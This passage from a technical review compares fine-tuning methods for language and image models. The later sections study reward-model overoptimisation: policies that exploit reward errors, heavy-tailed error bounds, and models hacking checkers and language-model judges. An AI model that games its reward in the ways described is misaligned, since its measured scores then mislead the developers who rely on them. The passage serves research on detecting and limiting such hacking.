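PPO beat DPO, as in the other comparisons from 2024. But EXO beat PPO using only samples from the supervised model, so online sampling isn't the only way to improve on DPO.

The two rows for scored samples are the best evidence on KL direction, because both methods match the same soft targets. In the rows for human pairs, EXO also replaces the label "C won" with probabilities of 1 − ε and ε, which gives the margin a finite target, while DPO keeps the hard label. Some of EXO's lead there may come from the softened labels. The win rates also don't show how far each model moved from the reference, and EXO and DPO shared one set of hyperparameters, which may have suited EXO better.

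### Fitting log-ratios to actual rewards

When rewards are available for each answer, there is no need to reduce them to a preference. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, sample k answers to a prompt and fit the policy's implied rewards to the real ones by least squares:

$$L=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\big(\beta\ell_i-\overline{\beta\ell}\big)-\big(r_i-\bar r\big)\Big]^2,\qquad \ell_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

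The bars denote averages over the group. Subtracting them removes β log Z, as taking differences does in DPO. For a group of A, B and C at β = 1, the loss is zero when the centred log-ratios are −1, 0 and 1, values that match the tilt exactly. The loss lowers any log-ratio that has risen too far, so an update stops at its target, as in Kaddour's Target Policy Optimization.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the tilt is the only minimum if the sampling distribution gives some probability to every output the reference can produce. The samples can come from an older policy without probability ratios to correct for the mismatch. But the proof assumes unlimited samples. A training set with only A and C would not constrain the probability of B, whichever loss is used.

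In the main experiments, the old policy replaces the fixed reference. The guarantee then applies to each batch separately, and as with MPO, nothing limits the total drift over repeated updates. With β = 0.1 and 0/1 rewards, an exact solution would multiply the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e¹⁰ (about 22,000) in a single batch, and only the number and size of the gradient steps prevent this.

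On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GVPO beat GRPO on all five mathematics benchmarks, by an average of 5.3 points. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 20.7% against GRPO's 14.8%. The researchers tuned GVPO's learning rate but took the other methods' settings from earlier papers. They repeated the comparison with ten random seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a smaller but more reliable average lead of 1.2 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points on each benchmark.

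In a further test, Zhang and colleagues compared GVPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for the task, sampled summaries from it and scored them with a reward model. Training on this data raised the mean reward from 2.84 to 4.83 with DPO and to 5.75 with GVPO. Crowd workers preferred GVPO's summaries on 66% of 100 prompts, and three language models used as judges preferred them on 60% to 75%. Both methods learned from samples of the starting model, so fresh data can't explain the difference. Unlike DPO, GVPO used the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, and its loss has a finite target. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, and Zhang and colleagues don't report KL.

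Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, apply the same idea token by token. Under the optimal policy, a token's log-ratio, minus its expected value at that position, measures how much the token raises the expected reward. Adding these terms over an answer should therefore give the answer's reward minus the average for the prompt:

$$L_V=\frac12\left[\sum_t\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\right)-(r-\bar r)\right]^2$$

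KL_t is the divergence from the reference at token t, which equals the expected log-ratio. The terms inside the sum also serve as token-level advantages in a PPO-style update, so VIMPO, unlike GRPO, can assign different advantages to different tokens in an answer without a critic.

Kang and colleagues compared VIMPO with GRPO, but not with DPO, by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. VIMPO averaged 39.5% over four benchmarks and GRPO 37.4%. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO 32.2%. VIMPO's two-point lead in the first comparison is tentative because they ran each method once and tuned VIMPO's two extra coefficients but not the shared settings.

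VIMPO keeps the reference model fixed, but the reference hardly limits the policy. With β = 0.0005, fitting an answer whose reward is 0.5 above the average would require its summed log-ratios to exceed their expected value by 1,000 nats. The reference model here mostly provides a scale for dividing credit among tokens. The variant trained with only the value loss stayed much closer to the reference and learned more slowly.

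### The four families side by side

The table describes each method in its usual form. GVPO and VIMPO use DPO's formula for the reward but require as much sampling as GRPO.

| | RAFT | MPO | TRPO and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Best of K outputs from the current model | Samples from the old policy, or stored experience, with scores | New samples from the old policy, with advantages | Fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers |
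| Use of poor outputs | Discards them | Gives them small positive weights; preference-based MPO lowers their probability | Lowers the probability of below-average outputs | Lowers the rejected answer relative to the preferred one |
| What limits change | No explicit limit; exact selection allows at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats per round | KL limits on the target and on the network's update | TRPO: average KL. PPO: no incentive to push a sampled token's ratio past a set range | β scales the margin on the pairs; no limit on other outputs |
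| Relative to which model | The model that generated the round's samples | Old policy | Old policy, often with a KL penalty towards the reference | Reference model |
| Memory | One model at a time | Policy, old policy and usually a value network | PPO: policy, reference, reward model and critic; GRPO omits the critic. TRPO: also several vectors as large as the model | Policy and reference, or only the policy if the trainer stores the reference's log-probabilities first |
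| Sampling cost | K outputs per prompt, of which training uses one | Several per prompt or state, with reuse of old data | A new batch for every few updates | None; iterative DPO needs at least two labelled outputs per prompt in each round |

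## The same methods on image generators

PPO and DPO both use the probability of an output, which a language model computes by multiplying token probabilities. Image generators have no similarly simple way to compute it. RAFT needs only samples and their rewards, so it works on images almost unchanged, but the other methods need a substitute for the image's probability.

### Why an image's probability is hard to compute

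A diffusion model starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes a little of it at each of T steps until an image, x_0, remains. At each step, a network predicts the mean μ of the next image, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t, so the probability density of a single step is easy to compute. The density of the final image is harder to compute because it is an integral over all the sequences of noisy images that can end in it. A flow model instead learns a velocity that carries each noisy image towards a clean one, so the starting noise alone determines the result. Its density has an exact formula, but evaluating it requires tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space of images along the whole path, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

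Ordinary training avoids the problem. Developers add random noise ε to a finished image and train the network to predict it from the noisy version x_t and the prompt c:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

With suitable weights on the noise levels, this denoising loss is an upper bound on −log p(x_0 | c), up to a constant. RAFT can therefore sample and rank images as it does text, then fine-tune on the highest-ranked ones with the denoising loss. Only its optional KL-corrected ranking is hard to transfer, because it needs the log-ratio of each finished image's probability under the current model to its probability under the original model.

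### RAFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model that usually makes satisfactory images at 512 × 512 pixels but struggles at 256 × 256. Its developers had first trained it at the lower resolution, but it lost the ability to make good images at that size during later training. The prompts were the ten class names of CIFAR-10, an image-recognition dataset, such as "airplane" and "frog". An aesthetic predictor, which estimates how attractive people find an image, supplied the reward. RAFT kept the highest-scoring one in 20 images and trained low-rank adapters on them.

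The table also gives CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt. RAFT did not train on the out-of-domain prompts, such as class names from the CIFAR-100 dataset.

| Prompts | Measure | Before | After RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | CLIP | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| In-domain | Aesthetic | 4.63 | 6.14 |
| Out-of-domain | CLIP | 21.6 | 26.7 |
| Out-of-domain | Aesthetic | 4.64 | 6.07 |

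Training took 8.4 minutes, compared with 415 minutes for denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), a policy-gradient method for diffusion models.

The out-of-domain gains are about as large as the in-domain ones, so the model did more than memorise ten good pictures. But the task suits RAFT unusually well, because the model could once make these images and selection only had to restore that ability. The aesthetic predictor supplied both the training reward and an evaluation score. It also uses CLIP's image features, so the CLIP score is not a fully independent check. Neither score measures variety. The test shows that the loop works on a diffusion model and can fix a simple fault with little compute, but a speed comparison on ten one-word prompts is weak evidence about harder prompts.

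A second experiment, at 512 × 512, used a CLIP score as the reward. The RAFT team's blog post *An alternative of PPO towards alignment* gives the prompt "monet style cat" as an example. The original model mostly produced Monet-like scenes without a cat, and after RAFT every image had one. Selecting high-reward images can do this only if the model already produces some with cats. If one image in ten contains a cat, a set of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one.

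### Weighting images by reward

Reward-weighted regression keeps every sampled image and multiplies its denoising loss by a weight proportional to exp(r/η). This is MPO's M-step with the denoising loss in place of the log-likelihood.

MPO's limit on the target applies unchanged to image generators, because the target's KL divergence from the old policy can be estimated from the weights alone, without image probabilities. For K images sampled from the old policy, the divergence is approximately the sum of w_j log(K w_j). Four images with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 0.11 nats. MPO's second limit, on the fitted network, doesn't apply as directly because it compares the probabilities that two networks assign.

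### DDPO treats each denoising step as an action

The RAFT team's post claims that PPO can't be applied directly to Stable Diffusion. Dong and colleagues' reason is that an image's pixels appear all at once, not in sequence. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, gets round this by using the denoising steps as the sequence. As *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) sets out the method, the situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next image. The only reward comes at the end, for the finished picture. The gradient is

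$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

DDPO can compute the probability of each denoising step exactly, because each one is a Gaussian with a known mean and spread. The simpler version of DDPO takes one gradient step per batch of images. The other version weights the gradient by probability ratios so that it can take several gradient steps per batch, and it clips the ratios as PPO does.

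Clipping behaves differently on images because each step has many dimensions. At 512 × 512, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. If an update shifts the predicted mean of each number by only 1% of σ_t, the KL divergence of that one step is 16,384 × 0.01²/2 ≈ 0.82 nats, and the step's probability ratio falls outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 about 90% of the time. A developer therefore can't simply reuse a clipping range from language models.

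Memory is another constraint. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) uses DDPO as a baseline in its experiments, which had only enough memory to compute log-probabilities at two denoising steps. A limit based on only those two steps can't account for changes at the others.

DDPO also needs a separate average reward for each prompt. Suppose two images for an easy prompt score 8 and 6, and two for a hard prompt score 3 and 1. Measured against the overall mean of 4.5, the worse image for the easy prompt has a positive advantage and the better image for the hard prompt has a negative one. These errors cancel over unlimited samples, but they add noise in a finite batch. *PRDP* (2024), which introduced a method that trains the model to predict reward differences between images, reports that instability limits reinforcement learning on large prompt sets. With 512 prompts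 in a batch, DDPO had to use the overall mean. The paper's supplement tests whether this caused the instability by removing the per-prompt averages from a run with only 45 prompts, and DDPO became unstable there too. GRPO avoids the problem by averaging rewards over a group of samples for the same prompt.

DDPO's objective does not penalize moving away from the original model, so its ideal solution, like RAFT's, produces only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) starts from the DDPO formulation and tries to prevent this loss of variety.

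### DPOK adds a KL penalty at every step

*DPOK* (2023) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The quantity that matters is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images, which is as hard to compute as the image probabilities. DPOK penalises an upper bound instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_0)\big)\ \le\ \sum_t\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t)-\mu_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

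The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the two models' whole denoising paths when both use the same σ_t. Discarding all of the path except the final image can't increase the KL, by the data processing inequality, so the bound always holds.

The bound can be loose. For example, a two-step generator might first pick an intermediate image, L or R, with equal probability, and then produce A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from either one. If training raises L's probability to 0.9, the finished images have the same distribution as before, so their KL is zero, but the KL between the path distributions is 0.37 nats. Clipping has the same problem, because every path through L now has a ratio of 1.8 and every path through R a ratio of 0.2, although no output has become more or less probable.

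The bound also depends on the sampler. For the same shift in the means, halving σ_t quadruples the penalty, so a value of β that works with one sampler may be too strong or too weak with another.

*DLPO* (2024), a paper on training speech generators, reports that DPOK outperformed reward-weighted regression on text-to-image models in tests by DPOK's developers. DPOK differentiates the KL penalty at each step directly, while *DLPO* also describes an alternative that subtracts the penalty from the reward. The direct gradient, as written in *DLPO*, is less noisy but ignores how a change at one step affects which noisy images the model reaches at later steps.

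### Diffusion-DPO compares denoising errors

DPO's loss needs the log-ratio of each finished image under the trained and reference models. Diffusion-DPO, introduced in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), substitutes a difference in denoising error. The trainer adds the same noise to an image for both models and compares their predictions. If e is the squared error, the margin for a preferred image w and a rejected image l is proportional to

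$$\beta\big[(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)-e_\theta(w))-(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)-e_\theta(l))\big]$$

The margin grows as the trained model improves on the reference model more at denoising the preferred image than at denoising the rejected one. Training doesn't require generating images, and one random noise level per image is enough for an estimate.

The substitution doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Suppose the model's reconstruction error starts at 0.10 for both images, and training raises it to 0.12 for the preferred image and 0.20 for the rejected one. The margin improves, even though the model has become worse at reconstructing the preferred image.

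Human evaluators preferred images from the tuned version of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, over images from the original model with its additional refinement stage 69% of the time. This is good evidence that tuning improved image quality, but it doesn't show whether tuning also made the images more alike.

### Flow models and distance penalties

In a deterministic flow, the current noisy image fully determines the next one. The steps therefore have no probabilities from which to compute a ratio, and any change in the velocity makes the per-step KL infinite. Methods that treat generation steps as actions need a sampler that adds noise during generation. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO use such a sampler to apply GRPO's group comparisons to image generators.

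DiffusionNFT and AWM avoid step probabilities. A third-party summary of *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* describes them as "forward-process" methods. The forward process adds noise to a finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training, so these methods can train a model on generated images without retracing the sampler's steps.

Reward-weighted flow matching also trains on finished images. For an image y and starting noise z, the standard flow loss trains the velocity at the point (1 − τ)z + τy to equal y − z, where τ runs from 0 to 1. The weighted version multiplies each image's loss by exp(r/η). As with MPO, the model needs a separate penalty to stay near its starting point over many updates. A natural choice is the average squared difference between the new and reference velocities.

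This penalty limits how far images move rather than how much their probabilities change. If both models start from the same noise, their finished images differ by at most the accumulated difference in velocity, times a factor that depends on how sharply the velocity varies between neighbouring images. The average difference between the finished images is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that would turn one set of images into the other.

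KL and Wasserstein penalties restrict different changes to a generator. If two generators each always produce the same picture, and their pictures differ by one pixel, the KL divergence between them is infinite but the Wasserstein distance is tiny. The Wasserstein penalty therefore stays meaningful for deterministic flows. However, it allows a model to produce images that the reference never would, provided they are close to ones the reference does produce. Important changes, such as a different digit on a road sign, can also add very little to the distance.

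### Scores from 2026

Sol-RL, a 2026 method, speeds up training by generating candidate images at reduced numerical precision. *Sol-RL on A100*, a tutorial from the GPU computing provider Yotta Labs, lists ImageReward results for FLUX.1, a text-to-image flow model. ImageReward is a learned model of human preferences.

| Method | ImageReward score | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 1.49 | 1.04 |
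| Flow-GRPO | 1.53 | 1.08 |
| AWM | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1.67 | 1.22 |
| Sol-RL | 1.76 | 1.31 |

The two forward-process methods lead the two GRPO methods by 0.14 to 0.18 points. This fits the idea that step-by-step ratios are an inefficient way to learn from a finished image, but the result covers one measure on one model and comes from a tutorial that promotes Sol-RL. The listing includes no KL divergence or measure of variety, so a method could lead only because it moved further from the original model.

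In the tutorial's timings on FLUX.1, Sol-RL made image generation 2.33 times as fast and the whole training run 1.62 times as fast. If nothing else changed, generation took about two-thirds of the training time before the speedup. The timings for the models SD3.5-Large and SANA imply a similar share.

Generating training images at lower numerical precision takes less compute but can reduce quality. According to the summary of *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train*, training on images generated with 4-bit numbers lowered the score on HPSv2, another learned preference measure, from 0.369 to 0.354. The model learned to copy the distortions introduced by the low precision. RAFT also trains on generated samples, so it can learn their flaws in the same way.

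A learned scorer can give misleading results when it shares data with the model it evaluates. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents another fine-tuning method for diffusion models, therefore reports results from four scorers whose data sources differ from the training sets of the methods it compares. This makes the comparison fairer, but none of the four scorers measures variety.

### Which limits still hold

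| Method | Limit on change | What the limit guarantees for finished images |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Selection among K samples | Exact selection moves the distribution at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats per round, or 2.05 for K = 20; fitting adds its own error |
| Reward-weighted regression | Temperature η | The target's KL can be estimated from the rewards; the fitted model's cannot |
| DDPO | Clipped ratios at each step | No guarantee |
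| DPOK | KL penalty at each step | The penalised sum is an upper bound on the KL from the pretrained model |
| Diffusion-DPO | β times a difference in denoising errors | No guarantee, especially for images outside the dataset |
| Reward-weighted flow matching with a distance penalty | Squared difference in velocity | A bound on how far images move on average, often a loose one; no bound on KL |

DPOK's bound applies only to the sampler used to calculate it. If a developer trains with a noisy sampler but gives users a deterministic one, the two can produce different distributions of images, and the KL measured in training no longer bounds the change that users see.

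## What limits on policy change protect against

TRPO keeps each update small so that it can still use samples from the old policy to estimate the update's effect on the measured reward. But if the reward model overrates some kind of answer, even an accurately estimated update moves the policy towards such answers, and a small trust region only slows the move.

In the running example, outputs A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the rewards for A and B match their true quality, but C's true quality is 0. The average true quality then equals B's probability.

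| Policy | KL from the reference | Mean reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tilt at β = 2 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Tilt at β = 1 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Tilt at β = 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Only C | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0 |

True quality rises at first because B gains probability from A. It peaks at a divergence of about 0.24 nats, then falls as probability shifts to C. Repeating the β = 1 update produces first the β = 1 tilt and then the β = 0.5 tilt. Every update stays within 0.30 nats of the previous policy and raises the measured reward, but the second lowers true quality from 0.38 to 0.27 and the third to 0.13.

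A penalty for moving away from the reference model has a different purpose. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes it as a way to limit the damage from reward errors by keeping the policy near the outputs the reward model was trained on. In the example, the best β is about 1.1, but a developer could find it only by measuring true quality.

### True reward against KL

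The foundational measurement of this rise and fall comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-K or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

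If d is the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula using data up to K = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to K = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the reference, because its slope approaches infinity there.

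Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-K to raise the gold reward, and also far more to lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

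If errors in the scores were independent of true quality, and both were normally distributed and equally variable, half of any increase in the proxy score would be real, and true quality would keep rising instead of declining. Gao and colleagues infer that either the errors are distributed differently or something other than noise causes the decline. They expect the main cause to be errors that get worse as the policy leaves the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra length stops helping.

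Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. At a given KL from the starting model, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

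PPO's limit on each update also slowed the total drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why. Limiting each update may therefore give some incidental protection against reward errors, though its derivation does not guarantee this.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

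For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most of the largest models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference, and its win rate started to fall almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and its largest model showed little or none, which fits IPO's finite target for the margin.

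Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula itself.

The usual training measurements would not show the peak. For DPO and SLiC, both the training loss and how accurately the policy's implied rewards ranked pairs had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the decline.

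### Newer measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of κ nats, the gain in true reward satisfies

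$$\Delta\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term is the familiar limit on what any policy can gain at a given KL. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once κ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference can't raise the guaranteed ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with log(pM). The rule doesn't give developers a usable number, because p is an idealised quantity they can't readily measure.

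In the experiments, the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the proxies selected among up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt. The peak gold reward was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). If that pattern continued, repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing M to about 1.2 billion. The formula fits very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but using log M instead gives 0.990. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-K and an exponential tilt of stored samples without training a policy, so their results don't include the errors that training adds.

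*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking. The researchers saw severe reward hacking when they trained policies against language-model judges that give a verdict without reasoning first. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed similar reward hacking at every weight. A large enough penalty would still prevent it, because the model would hardly change.

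A KL penalty can preserve reward hacking when a checker accepts wrong answers. Suppose a checker passes both B and C, but C is a hack that makes up a quarter of the reference model's passing answers. C's share stays at a quarter for every β, because the KL-regularised optimum keeps the reference's ratio of B to C. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training one policy across many prompts reduced hacking below the reference's level in some conditions. In one such case, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed the benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other conditions, hacks took over completely when the model was trained without a penalty. The penalty helps only if the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

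### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a KL limit can fail. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given error size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

Their construction takes all outputs whose error exceeds some threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t. The average error then rises by about c or more, while the KL from the reference is roughly

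$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

If the error X is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average error by a fixed amount by making outputs with errors above t more likely, and the KL divergence this requires approaches zero as t grows. Suppose P(X > t) = t⁻³ for every t above 1. Under the reference policy, the probability of an error above 10,000 is then one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the average error by about 15 and requires a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, about 0.87, the same increase would require at least 150 nats.

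If true quality V is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference in KL must have nearly the same average quality. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The tilt formula leads to the same conclusion. The best value of the KL-regularised objective is β log Z, where Z is the reference model's average of e^(r/β). For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum. A hard cap on KL doesn't help either, because policies within the cap can have arbitrarily high measured reward.

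Selecting outputs by score is vulnerable too. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stronger conditions, that if one keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, their average quality returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. If scoring errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails, average quality instead grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

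These theorems show that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but not that training will find them. A RAFT round with 65,536 outputs would almost never contain a one-in-a-trillion error, and PPO also can't reinforce an output until it has sampled it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores raised Starling's reward only from 0.33 to 2.24. The text it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13.35 nats and average reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence that these models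 are not easy to exploit in the way the theorem describes, though it doesn't rule out rarer texts with much higher scores.

Overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore probably has another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's error depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact except on middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have mean zero and standard deviation 2. Neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed, and the scores are unbiased at every level of quality, but nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers.

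### Other protections against reward errors

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem. A 0/1 check is always bounded, though it can still pass wrong answers. Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose reward ignores the size of very large gains and losses.

Another option is to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference. The gain in mean reward can't exceed the reward's standard deviation times the square root of this divergence. In the t⁻³ example, a gain of 15 from error alone would require a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, however the policy achieved it. So as long as the reward's variance is finite, a policy can't gain a lot from error at a small chi-squared divergence, as it can at a small KL divergence. But the penalty restricts real improvements as much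 as exploits, and the bound doesn't show how well it works in training.

A developer can train an ensemble of several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty where they disagree. If three models score an answer 2, 2 and −1, taking the minimum removes the incentive to produce it. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles do not detect errors that all the models share.

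The curves that Gao, Rafailov and their colleagues measured all support early stopping, before quality passes its peak. So does the late drop in quality in the Gemma 2B run with preference-based MPO. The peak is hard to locate because the training reward keeps rising past it, so developers need a separate measure, such as human comparisons or a stronger judge not used in training.

Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during the run should also help. If each of k reward models covers a distance of d/k and the fitted constants stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula gives an extra true reward of b d log k. This result assumes that distances add up across rounds, and they did not test it.

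**Gradient regularisation.** *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes steering training towards flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the objective. It derives a link between flatness and reward-model accuracy, and finds the two correlated in practice. Across its language-model experiments, penalising large gradients worked better than a KL penalty, with results including higher win rates judged by GPT and no hacking of a language-model judge on mathematics tasks. The paper also reports that periodically resetting the reference model led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards. Resetting allows the model to drift further from its starting point, so this result suggests that distance from that point is a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted.

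Dong and colleagues propose monitoring RAFT's filtered dataset for signs of reward hacking. They removed stray emoji and # symbols, which shows that inspection can catch an obvious fault, but they ran no controlled test of how much inspection helps or whether it finds subtler faults.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a related, automated method called Dynalize. A language model periodically reads samples from training and writes penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every new sample. On clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With Dynalize, training could continue for longer and those results improved. The gains persisted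 even after the reward model was retrained on the discovered habits. Unlike RAFT's proposal, Dynalize changes the reward, so its success supports inspection in general more than dataset filtering.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training on a new task can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that this forgetting is closely linked to KL. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, run without a KL penalty, using dozens of settings. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO kept nearly all of the models' earlier performance, while supervised fine-tuning lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

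The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93% and total variation distance 80%, while no measure of change in the weights explained more than 58%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

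The image experiment also tested whether staying closer in KL to the starting model causes less forgetting. Many different labelings counted as correct, so Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the correct labeling closest in KL to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The source of the target distribution therefore mattered more than the type of loss.

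Training a model on its own correct answers gives it a target close to its current policy. If a checker accepts B and C, fitting the reference model's passing samples exactly gives a policy 0.92 nats from the reference model in reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that always passes is closer by that measure. Fitting someone else's examples that always show C would give a policy 2.30 nats away.

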